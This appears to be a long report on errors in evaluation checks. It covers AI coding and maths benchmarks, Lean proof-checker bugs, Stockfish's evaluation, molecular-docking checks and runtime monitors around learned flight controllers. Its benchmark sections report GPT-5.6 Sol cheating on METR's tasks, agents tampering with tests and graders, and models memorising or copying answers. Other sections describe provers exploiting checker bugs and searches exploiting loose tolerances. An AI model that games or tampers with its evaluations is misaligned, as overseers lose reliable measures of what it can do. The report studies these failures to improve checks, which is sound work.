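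The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description. A working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One of these tasks came from a fix for three separate bugs, and its tests check all three although the description covers only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

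The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If all the other problems are sound and no model can pass the faulty ones, the highest possible score is 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

Some models still pass the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter, "edit_only", that the description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the project concerned, had added the parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about the benchmark, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

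Memorised details are especially useful when the tests are unfair, because the model can use them to fill in what the description leaves out. A rising score may therefore mean that a model has seen more of the benchmark. For this reason, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, also taken from the history of real projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after another audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

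An automated filter analysed the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and inspecting the project's files, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

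If every broken task rejected all honest solutions, an honest system could score at most 72.6% by the first count or 65.9% by the second. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed many of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests that are too lenient, and a model may pass others by guessing what the tests require. Some models also copied the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because models had found the correct solutions in the projects' version histories.

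OpenAI had an interest in the result. Its agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in that index, but 64 to 84 on other tests. However, Artificial Analysis had already rejected the benchmark for its own reasons, and anyone can check the public tasks.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are original and mostly private, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. A model submits a short program that returns the answer, which is often a whole number. A checker is therefore unlikely to misread it, but the benchmark's reference answer can still be wrong.

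The research group Epoch AI announced in May 2026, on its benchmark page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. These problems, written by mathematicians, take a lot of work to recheck by hand, and the group published corrected scores only after a human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the final count was higher. The June revision corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% were affected and 338 remain. The rate was 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in the fourth, which contains research-level problems.

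Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, the 42% is a share of the whole benchmark. It includes every FrontierMath problem that Epoch AI corrected or removed, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier count of fatal errors. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose after the revision while rankings stayed broadly similar.

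### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity’s Last Exam* that a question could enter the benchmark only if leading models failed it. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to expert reviewers.

The filter keeps difficult questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models were marked wrong on all of them, these would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%. Filtering with stronger models would raise that share, because they would fail fewer of the sound questions but just as many of the faulty ones.

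Expert review did not remove all the errors from Humanity's Last Exam. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images, using independent experts and an agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The benchmark's organisers later did their own check and put the error rate lower, at 18%.

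In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked explanation. Several models also tried each question eight times apiece, and an internal team made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and a third group chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

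The 73% includes revisions that changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and uncertain questions, many of which may be sound. It is therefore not the share of answers that were wrong. Among the maths questions that failed the first stage, reviewers judged 36.8% of the answers wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they mostly could not decide.

One wrong answer concerned a method of speeding up language models, in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of proposals would be accepted if both models were the same. The original answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. It has been changed to exactly 100%, which is the share in theory.

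Models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2, for instance, rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on those questions and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full set. The seven models in the main results kept the same order, but some gaps shrank. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

Part of the gain could come from the repair method. Models helped to find faulty questions and suggested some corrections, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give. The experts made the final decisions, but a cleaner test would use corrections made without help from models.

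### Errors in both directions

A test can reject a correct program over a small detail. The Decoder describes a SWE-bench Pro task from the OpenLibrary project whose description asks for a single space but whose hidden test expects two, so a program that follows the instructions fails. Tests can also be too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers in OpenAI's second audit most often named this as the main fault, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Excessive leniency is easier to miss because a false acceptance leaves no failed attempt to investigate.

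*Veritas* tested the official checks of six benchmarks for both kinds of error, using solutions built so that their correctness was known in advance. The benchmarks are for AI agents, which do multi-step work such as editing files or handling a customer's booking. A reference solution should pass, while doing nothing or leaving out one step should fail. Adding a harmless extra step should not change the result.

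On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, 33 of the 146 tasks accepted a solution with a wrong or missing step. Another 24 required no change to the database, so an agent that did nothing passed the main database comparison, and it received full marks on 23 of them. None of the tasks rejected a correct solution for differing from the reference solution.

The checks in Agents' Last Exam were also more often too lenient than too strict. An AI agent read about 43,000 lines of checking code for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected faults. A second agent tried to refute each one and failed on 158. Of these, 91 made the check too lenient and 29 made it too strict, and most of the rest were missing checks or crashes. One check for a data-processing task compares five totals but not which customer each transaction belongs to, so a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer"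 gets full marks. The researchers confirmed faults in 27 of the 82 tasks by running a solution that the check misjudged.

DeepSWE, which Artificial Analysis chose to replace SWE-bench Pro, has hand-written tests designed to accept any program with the right features. *Veritas* rates them the strongest official checks it examined. But when the researchers removed one block of changes at a time from each task's reference solution, the checks for 36 of the 106 tasks they could test still gave full marks to at least one incomplete version.

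Much of the difference between DeepSWE and SWE-bench probably comes from how people write the tests. Tests taken from a human fix check the details of that fix, so they reject other good solutions, while tests that avoid such details are more likely to accept incomplete ones. Held-out tests that combine several features, like those in SpecBench, can catch some incomplete solutions without requiring a particular implementation.

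### When the scoring rule decides the result

A benchmark with correct answers can still fail to give a usable result if a model cheats, because someone has to decide how to score the cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

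METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. As R&D World reports, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on what METR did with the attempts it classed as cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
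|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's attempts are the same in each case. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes the data for several of the longest tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that these tasks are the most informative. Without them, the upper end of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours is also far longer than any task in the suite, so it relies on extrapolation.

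Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring how often the model does the work as instructed. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get a pass by any means, which is weak evidence of programming ability. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes in its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the text before publication.

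Agents have also interfered with the tests and grading systems used to judge them (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*).

### How the choice of items biases an audit

The headline percentages from these audits measure different things, mainly because the auditors chose items in different ways.

| Benchmark | Items examined closely | Result | Share of whole benchmark |
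|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which o3 often failed | 82 faulty | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, which a filter flagged | 200 or 249 broken | At least 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 147 corrected or removed | 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | 321 without images | About 30% contradicted by research | Unknown for other subjects |

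The figures for the two coding benchmarks count every task outside the selected group as sound, so they are minimums, but only if the reviewers were right about each task they marked as flawed.

The 59.4% rate is unlikely to hold for all of SWE-bench Verified, because 297 of its 500 problems would then be faulty, and the best model had passed about 404. Problems that models fail are more likely to have unfair tests, so an audit of those problems finds a higher rate of false rejections than an audit of the whole benchmark would.

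Such an audit also misses most false acceptances, because tests that are too lenient record failures as passes. An earlier study, which *Veritas* cites, found that 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had tests that accepted wrong solutions. Removing parts of a correct program, as *Veritas* did with DeepSWE, has the opposite bias, since it can only reveal tests that are too lenient. The *Veritas* audits of τ²-bench and Agents' Last Exam looked for tests that were too strict as well as too lenient, so they are better evidence that leniency is the more common fault in those benchmarks. Most of the test solutions in *Veritas* were artificial, however, and real agents may make mistakes that are harder to judge.

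A random sample would avoid most of these problems. If auditors drew 100 items at random and found 20 faulty, they could estimate that roughly 12% to 28% of the whole benchmark is faulty. The sample should include items that models passed, and the auditors should not know which ones those are. Auditing suspicious items is still better for repairing as many errors as possible in limited time, because reviewers look where errors are likely.

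Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points on average after experts repaired badly worded questions, so low confidence may be a sign of a faulty question. But AI auditors raise many false alarms. In the audit of Agents' Last Exam, a second AI agent rejected 565 of the first agent's findings, mostly because the supposed fault was intended or less serious than claimed.

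### Repairing and retiring benchmarks

Correcting a benchmark makes its new scores hard to compare with its old ones, so earlier models have to be rerun. Epoch AI reran some earlier models after revising FrontierMath. FutureHouse took the simpler approach of releasing a smaller set of vetted questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Correcting a benchmark's errors does not undo models' memorisation of its answers, so retirement suits SWE-bench Verified better than FrontierMath, most of whose problems are private. However, outsiders cannot check the answers to private problems. OpenAI also helped to fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

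Replacing a benchmark can change rankings more than correcting one. When Artificial Analysis switched from SWE-bench Pro to DeepSWE, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the overall index and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

OpenAI now calls for experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically to test models, instead of adapting tests from old projects. This should reduce mismatches between task descriptions and tests. It won't be enough without independent checking, since experts also wrote FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam specifically to test models. Repeated repairs don't remove every error either. A corrected version of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench came out in May 2026, and another new version followed in August. *Veritas* was able to test 33 tasks from the August version, and six of them accepted defective work.

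## Case histories: proof checking, chess and molecular docking

Proof checking, chess and molecular docking show how expert-written rules hold up over a longer period than a benchmark audit covers. In all three, learned systems took over work that experts used to do or program by hand. People had written down exact conditions, such as what counts as checkmate, and estimates of quality, such as how much a bishop is worth. Most of the exact conditions are still in use, although the programs that apply them have needed repairs, while the estimates have held up less well.

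### How Lean accepts a proof

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013 at Microsoft, where researchers used tools like it to prove that software had no bugs. He recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program correct cost ten times as much as building it. AI has since made formal proofs far easier to produce. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned a five-year project to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and de Moura says AI did it in 11 days.

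A Lean file contains a formal statement and, usually, instructions for proving it. Programs called tactics turn those instructions into a complete proof, and the kernel then checks every step against a fixed set of rules. For example, to prove that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers, a tactic might search the library and find a matching theorem. The kernel confirms that the theorem matches the statement and follows from what it has already accepted. Because the kernel checks the finished proof, the tactic can be unreliable, or an AI model can write the whole proof.

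People could not judge some recent proofs without a proof checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, with the help of the company's model, Claude. A day after he announced it, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody can read 17 million lines, but specialists can and must read the much shorter formal statement at the top.

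### What the kernel leaves unchecked

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant, and mistranslation is easy in Lean because every arithmetic operation returns a value. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0, as does taking the square root of −1 in the real numbers. The statement "(a − b) + b = a" is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, although it is true in school algebra. For example, (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 rather than 2.

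Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and found many other kinds of error in the formal statements. The Lean version of one linear algebra textbook problem left out a necessary assumption, that a space has finitely many dimensions. Another problem was to prove an inequality and find the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version included only the inequality. An early version of a third problem had contradictory assumptions, which made the theorem trivial to prove.

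Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One item, on whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 that gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but the left side is then 28 and the right side 40. The formula has x and u swapped. With u = 2 and x = 1, y is 4 and both sides equal 16.

The researchers ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, Lean could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample. The other findings are warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and some are false alarms. The versions overlap heavily, and one statement can trigger several warnings, so dividing 4,833 by 10,000 does not give an error rate. About half of the 398 certified faults come from one collection, ProverBench,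 whose files assert some statements as axioms, so a model can "prove" those statements by citing the axioms.

These faults can raise or lower a prover's score. The researchers corrected the statements of 20 problems with certified faults, none of which two AI provers had solved. One prover then solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores, and repairing those in another collection lowered the provers' scores. The Decoder, in *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*, reports that Mistral claims its model scores 100% on miniF2F, one of the five collections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers certified no faults in two versions of miniF2F and 13 in another, so a miniF2F score means little unless the developer names the version.

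Language models help find mistranslations but raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. Gupta and Joshi cite a related system that translates a model's answers into formal statements before trying to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, well below the 99% that rule-based maths checkers reach on easier material.

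A strong prover can also expose a bad statement by proving it too easily. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the trivial proof appeared. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) turns this into a method by having an AI auditor compare each formal statement with the published paper, test special cases and look for a suspiciously simple proof or disproof. A more capable system then makes the statements more reliable, provided someone investigates the easy proofs instead of counting them as successes.

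### Bugs in the checker itself

Proof checkers can be gamed, although researchers have sometimes treated this as impossible. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that did. In 2025, at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in Lean, outside its kernel, that let a tactic report success without a theorem that the kernel had checked.

In the summer of 2026, people found several bugs in Lean's kernel, often with the help of AI models. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already subvert the check by cruder means.

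The next bug was more serious. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, and the file hid an error there. Kiran Gopinathan, a developer, reduced the file to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. According to de Moura's account, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

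The recommended protection against dishonest proofs was comparator, a tool that limits which axioms and tactics a proof may use. According to Lean's release notes, it did not stop this exploit. Kumar's file also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, because that version had an unrelated bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

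Another bug was in how the kernel stored earlier results. When it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it recorded that A equals C, even though its own equality test might have failed if run directly on A and C. Whether the kernel accepted a proof could therefore depend on the order of earlier equality checks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits, both of which nanoda caught. Lean's notes from August describe a different false proof that both nanoda and the official kernel accepted.

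Independent kernels catch many bugs, and Lean now hosts a collection of them to which anyone can submit. They help less when they share code or ideas with each other. A kernel called lean4lean had the same fault that Kumar exploited, because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

Some users avoid slow kernel checking by having Lean compile a calculation and trusting the result, which means they must also trust the whole compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows Lean accepting a very short proof of the theorem that exploits a faulty function for cutting up strings. The firm found the fault with GPT-5.6 and stresses that it was not in the kernel.

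None of these bugs was in the kernel's rules of logic. Once the developers fix a bug, anyone can rerun old proofs through the new version, which is far easier than asking an expert to regrade thousands of answers. The risk is greatest when someone uses an outdated kernel to reward a model in training, because one invalid proof of "False" would earn full marks on every problem.

### Results with and without formal proofs

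In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. The proof takes up hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean, and members of the Lean community passed it through checkers they had built themselves. Superinteressante reports that mathematicians accept the logic but disagree about whether the proof answers the original question. A kernel cannot settle that disagreement. De Moura attributes much of the distrust to ethical objections to AI companies, though he has an interest in Lean's reputation.

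OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 includes some results with Lean proofs and some without, and the two groups deserve different levels of trust. To check a result with a Lean proof, a specialist has to read the statement and its definitions, then run current proof-checking kernels on the proof. The other results require someone to follow every step of the argument. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how many results are established.

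### Loose numerical checks

Many mathematical searches use a quicker check than a formal proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains the process with a packing problem. The program proposes centres for equal circles, and the checker rejects malformed answers and returns the largest radius that fits. In the paper, the mathematician is responsible for designing a score that reflects the intended problem.

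Checking that circles don't overlap is harder than it sounds, because computers usually round numbers and checkers allow for this with a small tolerance. Suppose two circles of equal radius have their centres exactly 1 apart, so the radius can't exceed 0.5. A checker that allows overlaps of up to one millionth will accept a radius of 0.5000004, since the circles overlap by only 0.0000008. A person would never bother to claim this as an improvement, but a search rewarded for every extra decimal place will find it.

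*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) describes searches that exploited loose numerical checks in this way. Exact arithmetic fixed the problem. In the example above, the centres could be at (0, 0) and (3/5, 4/5), so the squared distance between them is 9/25 + 16/25, which is exactly 1. An exact checker compares this with the square of 1.0000008 and rejects the larger radius. The intended condition, that circles must not overlap, did not need to change. In rare cases, the researchers could also turn a discovery into a formal proof.

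### Stockfish's hand-written evaluation

Stockfish, a free chess program, chooses moves by searching ahead and evaluating the positions it reaches. For years, it evaluated them using chess concepts that experts wrote into the code and tuned in test games. In August 2020, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains, its developers added a neural network trained to do the same job using the evaluations of millions of positions.

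They compared the two by playing games. Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points. A lead of d points means an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. In the first test below, the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which is a score of 63%, or a lead of 92.8 points.

| Test | Games | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network replaces hand-written evaluation, fast games, 2020 | 60,000 | +92.8 |
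| Same comparison, longer games on eight threads, 2020 | 40,000 | +89.5 |
| Hand-written evaluation removed entirely, 2023 | 100,000 in each of three tests | −2.4, −1.7 and −1.7 |

Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. The developers kept the old evaluation in the program, hoping it might suggest new inputs for the network, but nothing came of this. By 2023, the program used it only for positions where one side was so far ahead that speed mattered more than accuracy. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that the old evaluation was deleted because it took up about a quarter of the code and added only roughly two Elo points.

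In a forum discussion in July 2023, one user asked why the developers hadn't kept the hand-written evaluation as an option, and syzygy (2023), in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, replied that it was a lot of code to maintain. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, gained up to 27 points over its predecessor. It used a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide, which took over the last task that the experts' formula had done. According to the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the hand-written evaluation is about 250 points weaker than the network, which corresponds to an expected score of 19%.

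The rules of chess stayed the same throughout, and every figure in the table comes from counting wins, draws and losses under those rules. If the developers had judged the network by how closely it agreed with the experts' formula, they would have marked it down wherever it improved on that formula.

Endgame tablebases have lasted for the same reason as the rules of chess. A tablebase lists the true result of every position with up to a set number of pieces, currently seven. A program builds one by starting from every checkmate and working backwards. It marks a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. When no more positions can be marked, the rest are draws. A stronger engine cannot overturn these results, and programmers can use them to find an engine's mistakes.

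Even so, a tablebase is correct only for the rules its author encoded. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A tablebase that ignores this rule lists as won some positions that a player could not win in a tournament. Similarly, a Lean theorem can be true but fail to capture the intended problem.

### PoseBusters and molecular docking

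Molecular docking predicts how a small molecule, such as a drug, fits into a protein. Researchers call the predicted arrangement a pose. They usually compare the pose with a laboratory structure by squaring the distance between each atom's predicted and measured positions, averaging the squares and taking the square root. By convention, a result under 2 ångströms is a success. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.

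A pose can pass this test and still be physically impossible. For example, a prediction for a 25-atom molecule might place 24 atoms 0.5 ångströms from their correct positions and one atom 4 ångströms away. The overall error is √((24 × 0.25 + 16) / 25), or 0.94 ångströms, which passes easily. But the misplaced atom must be at least 2 ångströms from any atom it should be bonded to at a distance of 1.5 ångströms, so that bond is at least a third too long.

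*PoseBusters* (2023) is a free software package that looks for such faults. It checks whether bonds have plausible lengths and whether atoms sit closer together than their sizes allow. It also checks stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, because two molecules with the same atoms and bonds can be mirror images, and a drug's mirror image may not work. The study found that AI-based docking methods failed to produce physically valid poses and did not generalise to proteins unlike those they had trained on. Traditional docking programs produce fewer invalid poses because their developers built rules about bonds and collisions into the search.

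Learned docking methods improved quickly, and in 2024 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 3 as more accurate at placing molecules than traditional docking programs, which use hand-designed formulas to estimate how well a molecule fits. Its developers acknowledged that it sometimes returned molecules with the wrong handedness or with overlapping atoms. Basic physical checks could therefore still find errors in its output, even though it was more accurate than the programs built on experts' formulas.

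These checks cannot rank two systems that each produce valid poses 99% of the time, but a company that screens a million molecules with either system would still need them to find about 10,000 impossible poses. A pose can also pass the checks and be wrong, because they do not detect when a well-formed molecule is in the wrong part of the protein.

### How far the pattern holds

Chess is the clearest case of exact conditions staying in use after expert estimates were replaced, but the experts' formula for judging positions was part of the player, not a check on it. Its removal shows that a learned component judged positions better than the formula did. It doesn't show whether an expert-written rubric would fail in the same way when used to check someone else's system.

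The division between exact conditions and estimates is also not clear-cut. A formal statement is exact once written, but many statements in the Lean audit were wrong. PoseBusters relies partly on estimates, since people had to choose how long a bond can be before it counts as a fault. Those choices have lasted so far, perhaps because they set generous limits on what is possible and are not used to rank valid poses.

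Another explanation is that these fields had an independent way to test which method was better. Stockfish's developers could play 100,000 games, and chemists could compare a pose with a measured structure. A clinician's idea of good advice is harder to test. In such a field, an expert estimate might stay in use for decades because no one can show that it has been surpassed, so its long use doesn't show that it is sound.

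These three fields were chosen after the outcome was known, so they cannot show how often the pattern holds, especially since all three are unusually well suited to exact conditions. A fairer test would list the checks used across many fields in, say, 2010. Researchers would sort them into exact conditions and estimates without knowing what happened next, then look up which ones people still rely on and whether they still catch errors.

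## Flight tests and certification of monitors around learned controllers

Engineers have built runtime monitors for aircraft for decades, mostly to check human pilots and conventional software. Since 2022, they have also used these monitors to check neural networks in a few closely supervised flight tests.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the usual arrangement in the 1990s and called it Simplex. Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws that Boeing had developed for the 747.

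A Simplex system has a main controller, a fallback controller, a runtime monitor and a switch that decides which controller's command reaches the aircraft. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the main controller may be a person, a neural network or any software too complex to verify fully, while the fallback continuously computes a safe command. For certification, engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which are simple and rarely change. Some designs simulate the fallback's manoeuvre during the flight and keep in reserve the last one found to be safe, so the fallback itself doesn't have to be verified.

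The aircraft standard ASTM F3269 extends this layout to several fallbacks. One might avoid the ground, another might avoid other aircraft and a third might keep out of no-fly zones. These can conflict, since an aircraft that climbs to clear a hill may climb into another aircraft's path. Hobbs and colleagues describe choosing between fallbacks as an open research problem. One approach is to combine the monitors into a single system that accounts for all the dangers together.

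### Switching and smaller corrections

Switching to a fallback controller replaces the main controller's whole command. If the main controller steers the aircraft toward the limit again as soon as it regains control, the aircraft may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out moving parts. Designers can reduce this by keeping the fallback in control until the danger has passed.

The alternative is a filter that makes the smallest safe change to the command. Let h be the margin to a limit, such as height above a minimum altitude. The filter chooses the command closest to the requested one that satisfies

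dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small.

Suppose α is 0.1 per second and, for simplicity, the aircraft can change its rate of descent instantly. The filter then allows a descent rate of up to 100 feet per second at 1,000 feet above the minimum, and up to 20 feet per second at 200 feet above it. If the main controller commands 50 feet per second, the filter does not change the command until the aircraft is 500 feet above the minimum, then slows the descent gradually. A switching monitor would allow 50 feet per second until the last safe moment and then command a pull-up. The filter intervenes more smoothly, but it needs more computing and a mathematical model of how each command affects the margin.

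### One intervention, step by step

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that mixes the two commands. Many times during an approach to a no-fly boundary, it goes through these steps:

1. It reads the aircraft's position, direction, roll and other measurements.
2. It simulates the fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from that state.
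3. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path.
4. It converts this margin, h, into a weight λ = e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant. If the margin is zero or negative, λ is 1.
5. It sends the aircraft (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the fallback's command.

In the invented example below, β is 0.5 per second. The pilot commands a roll towards the boundary at 40 degrees per second, and the fallback commands a roll away from it at 10 degrees per second.

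| Margin | Weight of fallback, λ | Roll rate sent to aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.01 | 39.7° per second towards boundary |
| 2 seconds | 0.37 | 21.6° per second towards boundary |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.78 | 1.1° per second towards boundary |
| 0 seconds | 1.00 | 10° per second away from boundary |

In one flight test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. After about 25 seconds, the system's commands began to differ sharply from the pilot's, and the system banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. For about the next 30 seconds, the pilot tried to roll towards the boundary, but the system had almost full control and held the aircraft on course. In other tests, the pilot regained control by turning away from the boundary, which increased the margin and lowered λ.

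### Testing Guardrails with a hostile pilot

The tests took place in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out flight control software. Over five flights, a human pilot completed 14 planned tests, many of them attempts to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and never crossed the no-fly boundary.

The system enforced the g-force limit less exactly. It never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured force exceeded that by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues still report a 100% success rate, so their definition of success allows small violations. Their model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

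The aircraft bobbed up and down near the minimum altitude as the pilot pushed against the system. Making the fallback more forceful would reduce this but leave the pilot with less control. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, and the researchers suggest adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow.

A pilot trying to break the limits is in one way a harder test of the monitor than a neural network not trained to do so. But training a network for thousands of simulated hours with the monitor in place might expose weaknesses that a pilot would not find in five flights.

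### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A had already flown neural networks, but inside an older switching system. The US defence programme Air Combat Evolution carried out 12 AI flight tests in December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. By September 2023, the programme's AI agents were flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in total and says the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

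The aircraft's safety system, which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current reports that the system did not change when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft for AI in 2022. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the experience "disconcerting" because things still seem to be going wrong at first. He said the system made every AI flight no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

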